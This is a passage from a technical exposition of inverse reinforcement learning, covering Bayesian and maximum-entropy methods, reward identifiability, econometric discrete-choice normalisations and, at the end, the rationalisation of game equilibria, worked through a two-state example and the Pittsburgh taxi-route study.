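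The two-state world shows how little the data can add to the prior. Suppose the prior is uniform on the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the agent maximises exactly. The observed policy rules out the half of the square where x > y and leaves the other half uniform, with mean (−1/3, 1/3). Swapping x and y maps one half onto the other without changing x + y or |x − y|, so the observer's beliefs about these two quantities stay the same. If the prior had been uniform on rewards between 0 and 1, the mean would have been (1/3, 2/3).

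The posterior mean reward is a natural summary for an observer who has to act. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss, so the observer doesn't need to evaluate each candidate policy against each possible reward. Computing the mean requires sampling from the posterior. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, speeds this up by keeping track of the current optimal policy and updating it when a step changes which policy is optimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler with much simpler steps, which scales better and also handles continuous states.

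Choi and Kim found that the posterior mean reward can contradict the demonstrations. In their example, five states form a chain, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns it to the left end. The demonstrator always chooses the first action, which is optimal. Even with a prior centred on the true reward, the posterior mean makes the second action optimal at the left end. This can happen because a noisy likelihood leaves some probability on rewards that don't make the demonstrations optimal, and these can move the mean outside the feasible set. If the observer assumes exact optimality, the mean stays feasible because the feasible rewards form a convex cone.

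Choi and Kim prefer the single most probable reward, which in their example agrees with the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir had argued against this choice because a single peak poorly represents a posterior that has several. If an observer believes the model, it is not an error for the posterior mean to disagree with the demonstrator, who may have made a mistake. An observer who trusts the demonstrator should instead raise α.

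The most probable reward links the Bayesian approach to the margin rules. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Choi and Kim show that maximum margin planning, without its loss term, corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The penalties these methods place on large rewards therefore act as priors, although their inventors had not presented them as beliefs about agents.

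### Averaging over everything that fits

An observer may need to act in a new environment without having any beliefs to put into a prior. Suppose again that the controls in L have been swapped, the agent starts in L, and the only candidates are the place reward and the action reward. Going to R loses nothing under the place reward and 1 under the action reward, while pressing "move" and remaining in L loses 9 under the place reward and nothing under the action reward. An observer who guards against the worst case goes to R. So does one who averages the two rewards with equal weights, since going to R is then worth 9 and remaining in L is worth 5. An observer who plans with whichever reward the software happened to return could go to R or remain in L, depending on that reward.

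Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods along these lines. They favour averaging because they consider planning with an arbitrary reward too optimistic, and guarding against the worst case often too cautious and hard to compute. But the average over an unbounded cone of rewards is infinite or undefined, so the observer has to bound the cone.

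Lazzati and Metelli prove that limiting every reward to the same range, as the uniform prior does, can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. For example, with state-only rewards in the two-state world, half of the square of possible rewards makes going to R optimal and the other half makes going to L optimal. The two remaining policies, always staying and always moving, are optimal only on the diagonal, which has no area. Lazzati and Metelli therefore limit the values and gaps instead of the rewards, and scale the limits so that every deterministic policy receives the same volume of rewards.

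With this cut, the recipe for the feasible set gives a simple formula for the average reward, or centroid. Values range evenly over positive and negative numbers, so they average to zero. The gap is zero for the observed action and averages half its upper limit for every other action. After shifting and rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the action the agent takes in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In states the agent never visits, every action has the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. For a noisily optimal agent, the centroid is log π(a|s). If the behavioural model is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

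In the two-state world, the centroid equals the action reward. Planning with it therefore keeps the agent in L after the controls there are swapped, whereas planning with the equal average of the two candidates made the agent leave. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency in a 10 × 10 grid, where the demonstrator moves right for a few steps and then stops. In a new grid with the arrow controls reversed, the policy planned with the centroid mostly replays the demonstrated actions, even though they now move the agent the other way.

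The transition law no longer appears in the formula, so the centroid is easy to estimate. For a deterministic demonstrator, it is enough to see each visited state once, without knowing where the other actions lead. But the centroid also does not depend on where the chosen actions led, even though many agents choose actions for that reason. The result also depends on how the observer names the actions. If the observer of the two-state world had recorded them as "go to L" and "go to R" instead of "stay" and "move", the centroid would have rewarded going to R, and the agent would still go there after the swap.

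Lazzati and Metelli use their distribution to treat policies equally when the observer has no other information, and they do not claim that real rewards follow it. Equal treatment is still a strong assumption. A grid of 100 cells with five actions has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and nearly all of them wander or get stuck in ways that no purposeful agent would. An observer who thinks the agent was probably heading somewhere has information that this average leaves out.

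## Maximum entropy as a rule for predicting behaviour

An observer can also set the reward aside at first and ask which prediction of behaviour the evidence supports. Abbeel and Ng had shown that a policy with the demonstrator's feature expectations performs as well as the demonstrator. But many policies, and mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations, and their method gives no reason to prefer one. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories with the greatest entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. They took this principle from Edwin Jaynes, who introduced it in 1957. It is appealing because the chosen distribution favours no trajectory more than the features require.

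### Deriving the rule

Suppose first that the result of every action is deterministic, so that the agent's actions alone determine its trajectory τ. Let f(τ) be the vector of feature totals along τ, and let f̃ be its average over the observed trajectories. The observer chooses the probabilities P(τ) that maximise the entropy −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Here these are a vector θ, with one number per feature, and a number μ for the total probability. At the maximum, the expression

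−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + μ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

has a derivative of zero with respect to each P(τ). That derivative is −log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ, so log P(τ) equals θ·f(τ) plus a constant, and

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all trajectories. The term θ·f(τ) looks just like a total reward, with θ as the reward per unit of each feature. Nobody assumed that the agent had a reward, though. The linear form comes from the constraints, which are linear in the probabilities.

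To find θ, the observer can maximise the likelihood of the data. The log probability of an observed trajectory is θ·f(τ) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ P(τ) f(τ), the predicted feature expectations. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

observed minus predicted. If the predicted trips contain too little motorway driving, the observer raises the weight on motorways. The gradient is zero exactly when the features match, so maximum likelihood within this family gives the same answer as maximum entropy. The log-likelihood is also concave, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

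Suppose the agent in the two-state world starts in L and chooses its next state twice, without discounting. The only feature is the number of times it chooses R. The possible trajectories are LL, LR, RL and RR, with totals 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the observed average is 1.5, the observer could match it by predicting RR three quarters of the time and LL otherwise, or by predicting RR and LR half the time each. The maximum entropy prediction is 9/16 for RR, 3/16 each for LR and RL, and 1/16 for LL, with θ = log 3, about 1.10. This is the same as choosing R with probability 3/4 at each step. An average of 1.5 is not evidence that the agent never switches states after its first choice, as the first alternative implies, or that it always ends in R, as the second implies.

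If the agent always goes to R and stays there, like the original demonstrator, the average is 2, which no finite θ can match. Increasing θ always improves the fit a little, unless the observer penalises large weights.

### What the rule selects

The rule selects a prediction of behaviour, and the reward weights are a by-product. People still use it this way. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal version described below to very large populations. It selects a policy and recovers the reward only implicitly, by matching features.

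More than one set of weights may produce the same unique prediction. Suppose the observer of the two-state world had used two features, times in L and times in R. These always add up to 2, so adding the same number to both weights changes no prediction, and the data determine only the difference between the weights, 1.10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two weight vectors predict the same behaviour exactly when they differ in a direction in which the fitting objective is flat. Such a direction exists when some weighted combination of the features has the same expected total whatever the agent does. An observer can make the weights unique by using few features, but only by ruling out every other kind of reward.

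### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model drivers' routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. Their model of Pittsburgh's roads had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of continuing at a junction. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on 7,403. Its 22 features were the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind.

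Given the start and destination of each test trip, they compared the route that each model predicted with the route the driver took:

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
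| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The action-based model uses the likelihood from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*). Maximum entropy improved on it by only one or two points of shared distance, but the difference in the probabilities was larger. The average log probability of a driver's route was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-based model, which makes a typical route almost three times as probable under maximum entropy. Ziebart and colleagues could also use these probabilities with Bayes' rule to estimate a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

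The experiment is good evidence that the rule predicts routes on a known road network. It could not test whether the weights were the drivers' real preferences, because nobody knew what those preferences were.

### Chance events

Road networks involve little chance, but in many problems the agent does not control what follows its action. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2 or −2 with equal chance. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues weighted each trajectory by exp(reward) times the probability of its chance events. The safe action then has weight e¹ = 2.72, and the risky one has

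½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76.

The predicted probability of the risky action is 3.76/(2.72 + 3.76) = 0.58, although it pays 0 on average and the safe action pays 1.

This happens because the formula averages exp(reward) instead of the reward, so large gains dominate. It would predict that an agent chooses a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of 20, and otherwise nothing, over the safe action 99% of the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the modelled agent as able to choose a lucky outcome, subject to a penalty given by the logarithm of its probability. In the predicted trajectories, the risky action wins 98% of the time and the average reward is 1.54, which is more than any real policy could achieve. Running the resulting policy in the real environment therefore breaks the match between observed and predicted features.

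Ziebart and colleagues adopted the weighting as a simplification to make the computation feasible. In their fuller model, the result of every action is drawn at random in advance, and the agent chooses as if it knew these results. It would take the risky action with probability 0.73 when the gamble was going to win and 0.05 when it was going to lose, or 0.39 on average. This is less extreme, but the agent is still responding to information it cannot have.

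Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the problem by changing which entropy the observer maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the chance events. In the example, taking the risky action adds log 2, about 0.69, from the coin toss alone, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Causal entropy counts only the choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows at the time. With discounting, it is

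H(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ))].

The observer maximises H(π) over policies, using the true transition law and again matching the feature expectations. With multipliers for the matching constraint, the objective becomes

H(π) + θ·(predicted features − observed features).

For a fixed θ, the observed features are a constant. What remains is the discounted total of the reward θ·φ(s,a) plus entropy, where φ(s,a) holds the features of one action in one state. The solution is therefore the softmax policy of a noisily optimal agent with λ = 1, whose values satisfy

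V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

This equation would be the ordinary Bellman equation if it had a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. The observer solves it for the current θ, adjusts θ in the direction of observed minus predicted features, and repeats. In the example, Q is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, so the risky action has probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The causal version and the trajectory formula agree when the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting.

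Two ways of fitting θ, matching features and maximising the likelihood of the observed actions, can also give different results when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two are equivalent given unlimited data, but that on a finite sample they are guaranteed to agree only when transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, the feature totals may partly reflect demonstrators' luck. Matching features is still a convex problem, whereas maximising the likelihood in general is not.

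Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version in 2010 on a simulated helicopter that had to hover. The training data, five flights of 100 steps, suited the method because they were generated by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. Maximum margin planning led to poor control, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the costs learnt with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, when judged by the true costs.

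### Does the trajectory formula assume a myopic agent?

The original trajectory formula describes an agent that looks ahead. Cao and colleagues remark that it tacitly assumes a myopic agent, one that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r(s,a)) and ignores what comes later, but this is wrong if taken literally. Suppose the agent in the two-state world starts in L and acts twice under the place reward. Its first action earns 0 either way, so a myopic agent would be equally likely to stay or move. Under the trajectory formula, the weight is e for each trajectory that begins with "move" and 1 for each that begins with "stay", so the predicted probability of moving is e/(1 + e) = 0.73.

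The remark does hold under the further condition that chance events keep their true probabilities in the predicted trajectories. After action a in state s, the formula gives the next state s′ a probability proportional to P(s′|s,a) times the total weight of everything that can follow from s′. For this to equal P(s′|s,a), all the next states that chance might produce must have the same total weight, and so the same value. If every action can lead to every state, the value at each step must be the same everywhere, and the agent can only prefer one action to another for its immediate reward. So in such a world, the trajectory formula describes either a myopic agent or one that reaches high-value states more often than the true probabilities imply.

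A noisy policy always has a myopic explanation. Cao and colleagues prove that any value function, including a constant one, is compatible with such a policy under some reward. In the example, an observer could explain the 0.73 by a reward of 1 for pressing "move", without referring to R.

### A cautious observer or a noisy agent

There are two quite different reasons to use the rule, and they support different conclusions about the agent.

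One reason to use the maximum entropy prediction is caution. Suppose an observer who gave probability q to what happens loses −log q. This log loss is small for a confident prediction that comes true and infinite for an event the observer had declared impossible. If the observer knows only the feature expectations, and the agent's behaviour may be anything consistent with them, the maximum entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case expected loss. This result is due to Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid. Ziebart and colleagues extended it to decisions that unfold step by step under a known transition law. They also note that the guarantee fails for methods that maximise a different entropy and then average over future events. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, applies the same argument to decisions, control and games.

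Without chance events, the proof is short. If the observer predicts exp(θ·f(τ))/Z(θ), the expected loss is log Z(θ) minus θ times the expected features. Every behaviour that matches the features therefore gives the same loss, log Z(θ) − θ·f̃. No other prediction can guarantee a smaller loss, because the agent might behave as the maximum entropy distribution predicts, and any other prediction would then do worse. In the example with an average of 1.5, the loss is 1.12 for every behaviour with that average. An observer who predicted only RR and LL would lose 0.56 if the prediction was right, but the loss would be infinite if the agent ever took LR.

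This argument assumes nothing about the agent's mind, so it supports no claim about the agent's reward. Suppose the observed trajectories come from many agents who are all exact maximisers. Three quarters want to be in R and always choose it, while the rest want to be in L and always choose it. The average is again 1.5 and θ is again 1.10, although no agent has a mild preference for R. The prediction still achieves the guaranteed loss of 1.12, but it is poor, because it gives a probability of 3/8 to trajectories that visit both places, which never occur.

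The guarantee also depends on the environment staying the same. If a road closes, the feature expectations will probably change, and the observer has no new ones to match. Reusing θ on the new road network makes sense only if θ describes something about the drivers that the closure doesn't change, and the argument from caution gives no reason to think it does.

The other reason is that the agent may really be noisy. Gleave and Toyer explain that, on this reading, the demonstrator's suboptimal actions are random mistakes. The weights are then an estimate of what the agent wants, and it is reasonable to reuse them in a new environment, within limits, because other rewards would produce the same noisy behaviour. But this is a fairly specific empirical claim about the agent. The odds between two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, and the noise must be equally strong in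 every state. A driver who is careful at motorway exits and careless in side streets violates the second condition.

Even if the softmax formula fits perfectly, the randomness may come from circumstances hidden from the observer, as in Rawat and Rust's derivation, rather than from mistakes. If the 27% of choices that go to the risky action are mistakes, someone who wants to help the agent should try to prevent them, but if they reflect hidden circumstances, preventing them would leave the agent worse off.

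Caution is reason enough to use the rule for predicting behaviour in the same environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour strengthen the case with a bound that holds even when no reward in the assumed family explains the demonstrator. Given enough demonstrations, the prediction error is at most a constant multiple of the smallest error possible within the family, plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/n for n demonstrations. Claims about the reward itself depend on the noisy-agent reading, for which evidence is harder to find. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review the use of these methods for travel in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and stress that a model can match observed paths without recovering preferences. They find that evidence from interventions and from transfer to other networks remains limited.

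### Which features, and which actions

The rule gives a prediction once the observer has chosen the features, but it provides no way to choose them. In the population of exact maximisers, adding a second feature that counted switches between L and R would have corrected the prediction. The observed number of switches after the first choice is zero, so the predicted probabilities of LR and RL would have dropped to almost zero. But if the observer gave every trajectory its own feature, the prediction would reproduce the observed frequencies exactly and assign zero probability to any trajectory not yet seen.

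The prediction also depends on how the observer divides behaviour into actions. Ziebart and colleagues argue for their method on this point, using an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Maximum entropy gives each route probability 1/3. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, and these probabilities change for the return journey. In that model, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

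Treating routes equally also has a drawback. If the two overlapping routes differ only in the last hundred metres, a driver may well think of them as one route, and then the action-based answer is better. Maximum entropy gives the shared stretch a probability of 2/3 only because the map has two ways to finish. Route-choice researchers have long known about this problem. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections for overlap, as well as the related problem that the analyst doesn't know which routes a traveller considered. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their taxi model to a limited class of reasonably good routes, partly to speed up computation and partly to limit the number of routes that go round in circles.

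The inferred weights change along with the probabilities. Suppose that in the two-choice example two identical buttons lead to R at each step, and only one leads to L. An agent with no preference would then reach R two thirds of the time. Matching the observed average of 1.5 now requires 2e^θ = 3, so θ falls from 1.10 to 0.41. The agent visits R as often as before, but the extra button cuts its apparent preference for R by more than half. The causal version gives the same result because it also counts each button as a separate choice.

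## What a noisily optimal agent reveals about its reward

If the agent really is noisy and the observer knows its noise level λ, the observer can use its mistakes to tell apart rewards that would produce the same behaviour in an exact maximiser. For example, lowering r(R,move) from 1 to −5 in the place reward doesn't change what an exact maximiser does, but with λ = 1 it reduces how often the noisy agent leaves R from 29% of the time to less than 0.2%.

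### Every reward behind a noisy policy

Cao and colleagues work out exactly what stays unknown. Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v of the state. The reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

then leads a noisily optimal agent to follow π, and v is the agent's value, entropy included. No other reward leads to π.

The proof starts with the noisily optimal agent's value, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which makes its softmax policy π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives the formula with v = V, so every reward behind π has this form. Conversely, the formula assigns a reward to any v. With that reward, and with v as the value of later states, Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1, λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals v(s), so v satisfies the equation for the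 value. That equation has only one solution because γ is below 1, so v is the value and π is the agent's policy.

With n states and k actions, the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. There are nk unknown rewards, so n remain free, one v(s) for each state. An exact maximiser's policy also leaves the sizes of the gaps between action values undetermined, but a noisy policy shows how those gaps compare, so only shaping remains undetermined.

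In the two-state world, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, suppose the agent takes its preferred action (moving in L, staying in R) with probability 0.8. If v = 0, the preferred actions have a reward of −0.22 and the others −1.61, which are the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2. If instead v(L) = 0 and v(R) = 10, staying in R has a reward of −0.22 + 10 − 9 = 0.78, and leaving has a reward of −1.61 + 10 = 8.39. The agent still stays 80% of the time, although the immediate reward for leaving is more than ten times as large, because leaving leads to a state with value 0 instead of 10. The action values are 9.78 for staying and 8.39 for leaving, and their difference of log 4 gives odds of four to one in favor of staying.

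All this assumes that the observer knows the action probabilities exactly, but they are hard to estimate when the agent is only slightly noisy. At λ = 0.1, an agent with the place reward takes the worse action about once in 8,000 steps. Someone who watched a thousand steps would probably see no mistakes, and could infer little more about the reward than if the agent were an exact maximiser.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

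An observer can remove most of the remaining freedom by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In the example, staying and moving in L must then pay the same:

−1.61 + v(L) − 0.9 v(L) = −0.22 + v(L) − 0.9 v(R).

This gives v(R) − v(L) = 1.39/0.9 = 1.54, and the corresponding equation for R gives the same number. The difference r(R) − r(L) is also 1.54, so the reward is determined up to an added constant. For an exact maximiser, the same assumption implied only that R was at least as good as L.

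Behaviour can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose a restless agent moves with probability 0.8 in both states. The equation for L again requires v(R) − v(L) to be 1.54, but the equation for R now requires −1.54. No state-only reward fits, whereas a constant reward did fit the restless exact maximiser. Cao and colleagues give a general test, which checks whether a set of linear equations in v has a solution. If there is none, they suggest the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. Passing the test is weak evidence for the assumption, because an agent that cares only about which button it presses, with rewards of −0.22 and −1.61, also passes. The observer then wrongly concludes that the agent likes R.

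Even when one state-only reward fits, others may fit too. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the agent's actions can influence the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state. If actions have deterministic results, we can check this condition by linking two states whenever the agent can choose to move to either from the same state, which may be one of the two. The condition holds exactly when a chain of links connects every pair of states. L and R meet it because the agent in L can choose either.

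One case that fails is a worker who picks one of several tasks each morning and one of several others each evening. The choices reveal preferences among morning tasks and among evening tasks, but the worker never chooses between a morning task and an evening task. With γ = 0.9, we could add 0.9 to the reward of every morning task and subtract 1 from that of every evening task without changing any of the worker's decisions.

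Random transitions can also make a reward impossible to identify from behavior. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Shiragur and colleagues describe a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, but the agent cannot affect how often it gets there, so it acts at random, just as it would under a constant reward.

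Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine relied on the state-only assumption in 2018, when they introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their aim was a reward that would still work in a new environment. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from a learner's, while it trains the learner to make them indistinguishable. The classifier relies on a score of the form

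g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s),

where g is supposed to become the reward and h the value. If the learner ends up matching the demonstrator perfectly, and no classifier could do better than chance, the score equals log π(a|s). This is the formula of Cao and colleagues with λ = 1, rearranged. In the two-state example it gives g(R) − g(L) = 1.54 again.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that g is then the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and the states are all linked. If g may depend on the action, the shaping ambiguity returns. If transitions are random, the score depends on which state the agent landed in while log π(a|s) does not, so the two may never be equal. Cao and colleagues add that the original condition is unclear about actions. If there is only one action and its outcome is random, all the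 states can be linked, yet watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward.

The method has worked in at least one hard test, which Rawat and Rust describe. Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A policy learned purely by imitation failed completely, but an agent trained on the recovered reward learned to crawl. This is good evidence that the recovered reward was useful in the changed body, but weaker evidence that it was the true reward, since other rewards might have favoured crawling too.

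### When the agent knows the end is near

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues let the reward depend on the action and assume instead that the problem ends after a fixed number of steps. The reward function is the same at every step. At the last step, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward. Its earlier choices then show how much it values the states it could reach.

A finite horizon can separate rewards that produce the same behavior in an endless problem. With λ = 1 and no final step, the action reward and the place reward multiplied by 10/9 both lead the agent to take its preferred action with probability 0.73. At the last step of a finite problem, the agent with the action reward still does so, but the agent with the place reward chooses each action with equal probability because it no longer matters where it goes next.

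Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each combination of state and action, and an arrow to every combination that can follow. They assume that the result of each action is deterministic and that every point can reach every other. A long enough horizon then identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle in the graph. The worker with morning and evening tasks fails this condition, because every cycle has an even length. Adding one action that leaves the agent where it is, which creates a cycle of length 1, would be enough to meet it. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists to let mice stay put in a maze if they want to infer what the mice like.

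Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, if the actions' effects are varied enough. But with discounting, an agent far from the end behaves almost as if there were no end, so the useful evidence comes from the last few steps, and a mouse that doesn't know when the experiment will stop doesn't provide it.

### Noise level and scale

So far the observer has known λ. Without it, the observer can't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves Q/λ, and therefore the policy, unchanged. The agent in the example could have 1.54 times the place reward and λ = 1, or the place reward and λ = 0.65. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting λ to 1, which measures rewards in units of the agent's noise.

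This is harmless for one agent whose noise stays the same, but it makes agents hard to compare. If one driver takes the faster road 90% of the time and another 70%, the first may care more about time or may just be less erratic. The inferred reward also depends on the assumed discount factor. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same behaviour would imply that r(R) − r(L) is 2.77.

### Random tastes instead of entropy

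Econometricians had reached the same result earlier, in dynamic discrete choice models. John Rust used such a model in 1987 to study decisions about replacing bus engines. The agent receives r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a taste shock, a random addition to the reward of each action. The agent sees the shocks, which the observer never does, before choosing the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so it makes no mistakes.

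Rust assumed that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, here with mean zero and scale λ. This distribution is convenient because the largest of several Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable. The largest Q(s,a) + ε(a) has mean λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is the value of a noisily optimal agent, and the softmax formula gives the probability that action a has the largest sum. Kang proves that the two models therefore produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

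The entropy term is also the average taste shock to the action the agent takes. When the agent takes action a, the shock to that action averages −λ log π(a|s). In the example, this is 0.22 for the preferred action and 1.61 for the other, which the agent takes only when the shocks favour it. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, the average is 0.50, the entropy of the policy.

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that the observed probabilities give the differences between action values directly:

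Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

Researchers could then estimate preferences without re-solving the agent's whole decision problem for every candidate reward. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by shaping. Cao and colleagues gave the same result in terms of entropy nearly two decades later.

### Normalisations

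To get a single reward, econometricians usually fix the reward of one action in each state, often at zero. This is the anchor action. With a known reward of zero for the anchor, the formula for r turns into a linear equation for v,

v(s) = −λ log π(anchor|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,anchor) v(s′),

which has one solution. The remaining rewards follow from v. If staying is the anchor in the two-state example, v(L) = 1.61/0.1 = 16.1 and v(R) = 0.22/0.1 = 2.2, so moving out of L pays 13.86.

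Other normalisations make the rewards in each state add up to zero, or fix the value of some reference policy. Van der Laan and colleagues show that these are all cases of one rule, in which the observer fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. Each choice of policy and averages picks out exactly one reward from the feasible set. An observer who has measured some rewards elsewhere can use them to set the averages instead of guessing.

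The rewards in each row of this table produce the same behaviour in the original two-state world, where the agent in L goes to R 80% of the time. The last column gives the predicted percentage after someone swaps the controls in L.

| Assumption | r(L,stay) | r(L,move) | r(R,stay) | r(R,move) | L to R after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 20% |
| v(L) = 0, v(R) = 10 | −1.61 | −9.22 | 0.78 | 8.39 | over 99.9% |
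| State-only, r(L) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 80% |
| Staying pays 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | under 0.1% |
| Moving pays 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 55% |

Making the rewards in each state add up to zero gives the first row plus 0.92 everywhere, and so the same prediction of 20%.

### The same environment and a new one

In the original world, for an agent that starts in L, going to R and staying there has a value 13.86 higher than staying in L for ever, whichever row we use. Van der Laan and colleagues prove in general that an observer can treat log π(a|s) as the reward and still get the difference in value between any two policies right, as long as the transition law and the discount factor stay the same. By contrast, the behaviour of an exact maximiser could leave even the ranking of two policies undetermined. Every reward that fits the noisy agent's old behaviour also predicts the same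 new behaviour after some changes to its situation, such as when a platform removes one of the options or the agent becomes less noisy.

Swapping the controls changes the transition law, and the predictions then range from almost never to almost always. Skalse and Abate found that ambiguity that is harmless in the original environment can be harmful in a new one. The ambiguity grows if the reward may also depend on the next state. Under the old controls, the agent never pressed "move" in L and stayed there, so the reward for that transition could be anything.

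Kang calls the anchor action "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can produce wrong predictions even when the fit is perfect. Both are right about the fit, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for prediction. Fixing one reward in each of n states takes n assumptions. Only one of them, the overall constant, is a free convention, and the other n − 1 are claims about the agent.

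Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who quits leaves the story for good, so the study set the reward for quitting, and all rewards after it, to zero. It then used the text of the chapters to estimate how much readers valued continuing, and predicted how they would respond to different paywalls. Zero is a plausible reward for leaving a story, but using it for every chapter assumes that quitting is always equally attractive, which may not hold if readers finish some chapters at bedtime.

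## All the payoffs under which observed play is an equilibrium

In a game, explaining one player's behaviour requires accounting for what the other players do. If the observer knows every player's strategy exactly and knows that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the payoffs that fit are about as easy to describe as the rewards that fit a single agent's optimal policy. But many more payoffs fit, and they can differ in ways that a single agent's rewards cannot.

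### Equal averages

In a game with two players, let u(a,b) be the payoff to one of them for action a when the other takes action b, and let y(b) be the probability that the other takes b. On average, action a earns

U(a) = Σ y(b) u(a,b),

with the sum over the other player's actions. In a Nash equilibrium, all the actions that a player sometimes takes must have the same average, because otherwise the player would do better to drop the worse ones. No action that the player never takes may have a higher average. Payoffs rationalise the observed play exactly when they meet these conditions for every player.

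The observer knows y, so the conditions are linear in the unknown payoffs. Each player's conditions involve only that player's own payoffs, so the observer can work through the players one at a time. As with a single agent, the feasible set is a cone, and constant payoffs always belong to it.

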